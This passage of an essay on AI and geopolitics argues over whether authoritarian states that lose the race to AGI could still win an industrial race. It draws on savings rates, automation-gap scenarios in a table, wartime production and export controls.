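The savings rate could make a big difference to growth. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Over five years it would grow 8-fold, while one that doubled every year by reinvesting nearly everything would grow 32-fold.

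Davidson makes a more general version of the argument in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He says the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because a country gained from having an educated, free population. If AI does the work, a country no longer needs such a population to compete, and democracies lose an advantage they have had for two centuries.

The length of the gap determines whether a lead in AI becomes a lead in industry. Suppose a democracy reaches AGI one year before an authoritarian rival, but the rival needs 30% less time to automate its factories.

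| Democracy's gap | Democracy automates factories | Rival automates factories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | year 3 | year 3.1 |
| 10 years | year 10 | year 8 |
| 30 years | year 30 | year 22 |

With a three-year gap, the democracy just stays ahead. With a ten-year gap, the rival leads by two years, which gives it a fourfold advantage if output doubles every year. Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that authoritarian regimes could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

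There are good reasons to doubt that authoritarian states build 30% faster, or faster at all. China saves more than 40% of its output and the United States less than 20%, but South Korea, a democracy, saves about a third. In the Second World War, American tank production grew faster from year to year than Soviet production, so democracies can also build quickly when they feel threatened. Binder expects the machine tools needed to build robots to be in short supply at first, so higher savings might not speed up growth much until industry has made more of them.

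In Big Think's *Economic Growth*, the economist Gary Becker says it is far from established that democracies grow faster on average. He thinks their results vary less, with fewer great successes and fewer prolonged disasters. That stability is a reason to prefer living in a democracy, but it is less reassuring in a race, which one very successful dictatorship could win.

Another common objection is that autocracies grew fast mainly by copying technology that richer countries had already developed. The objection is weaker here than usual, because an industrial explosion could consist largely of building more factories to existing designs.

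The best reply is that industry spreads power widely. Forethought itself expects power to be least concentrated when AI progress depends on the whole industrial base, because so many countries and companies control a necessary part of it. The United States and its allies produce more than half of world output and include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are all important to chipmaking. They already restrict exports of AI chips, and if they extended those controls to AGI itself, they might outgrow the authoritarian states instead. But they would have to hold together for the whole gap while their companies lost sales every year, which is much easier to imagine for 3 years than for 30.
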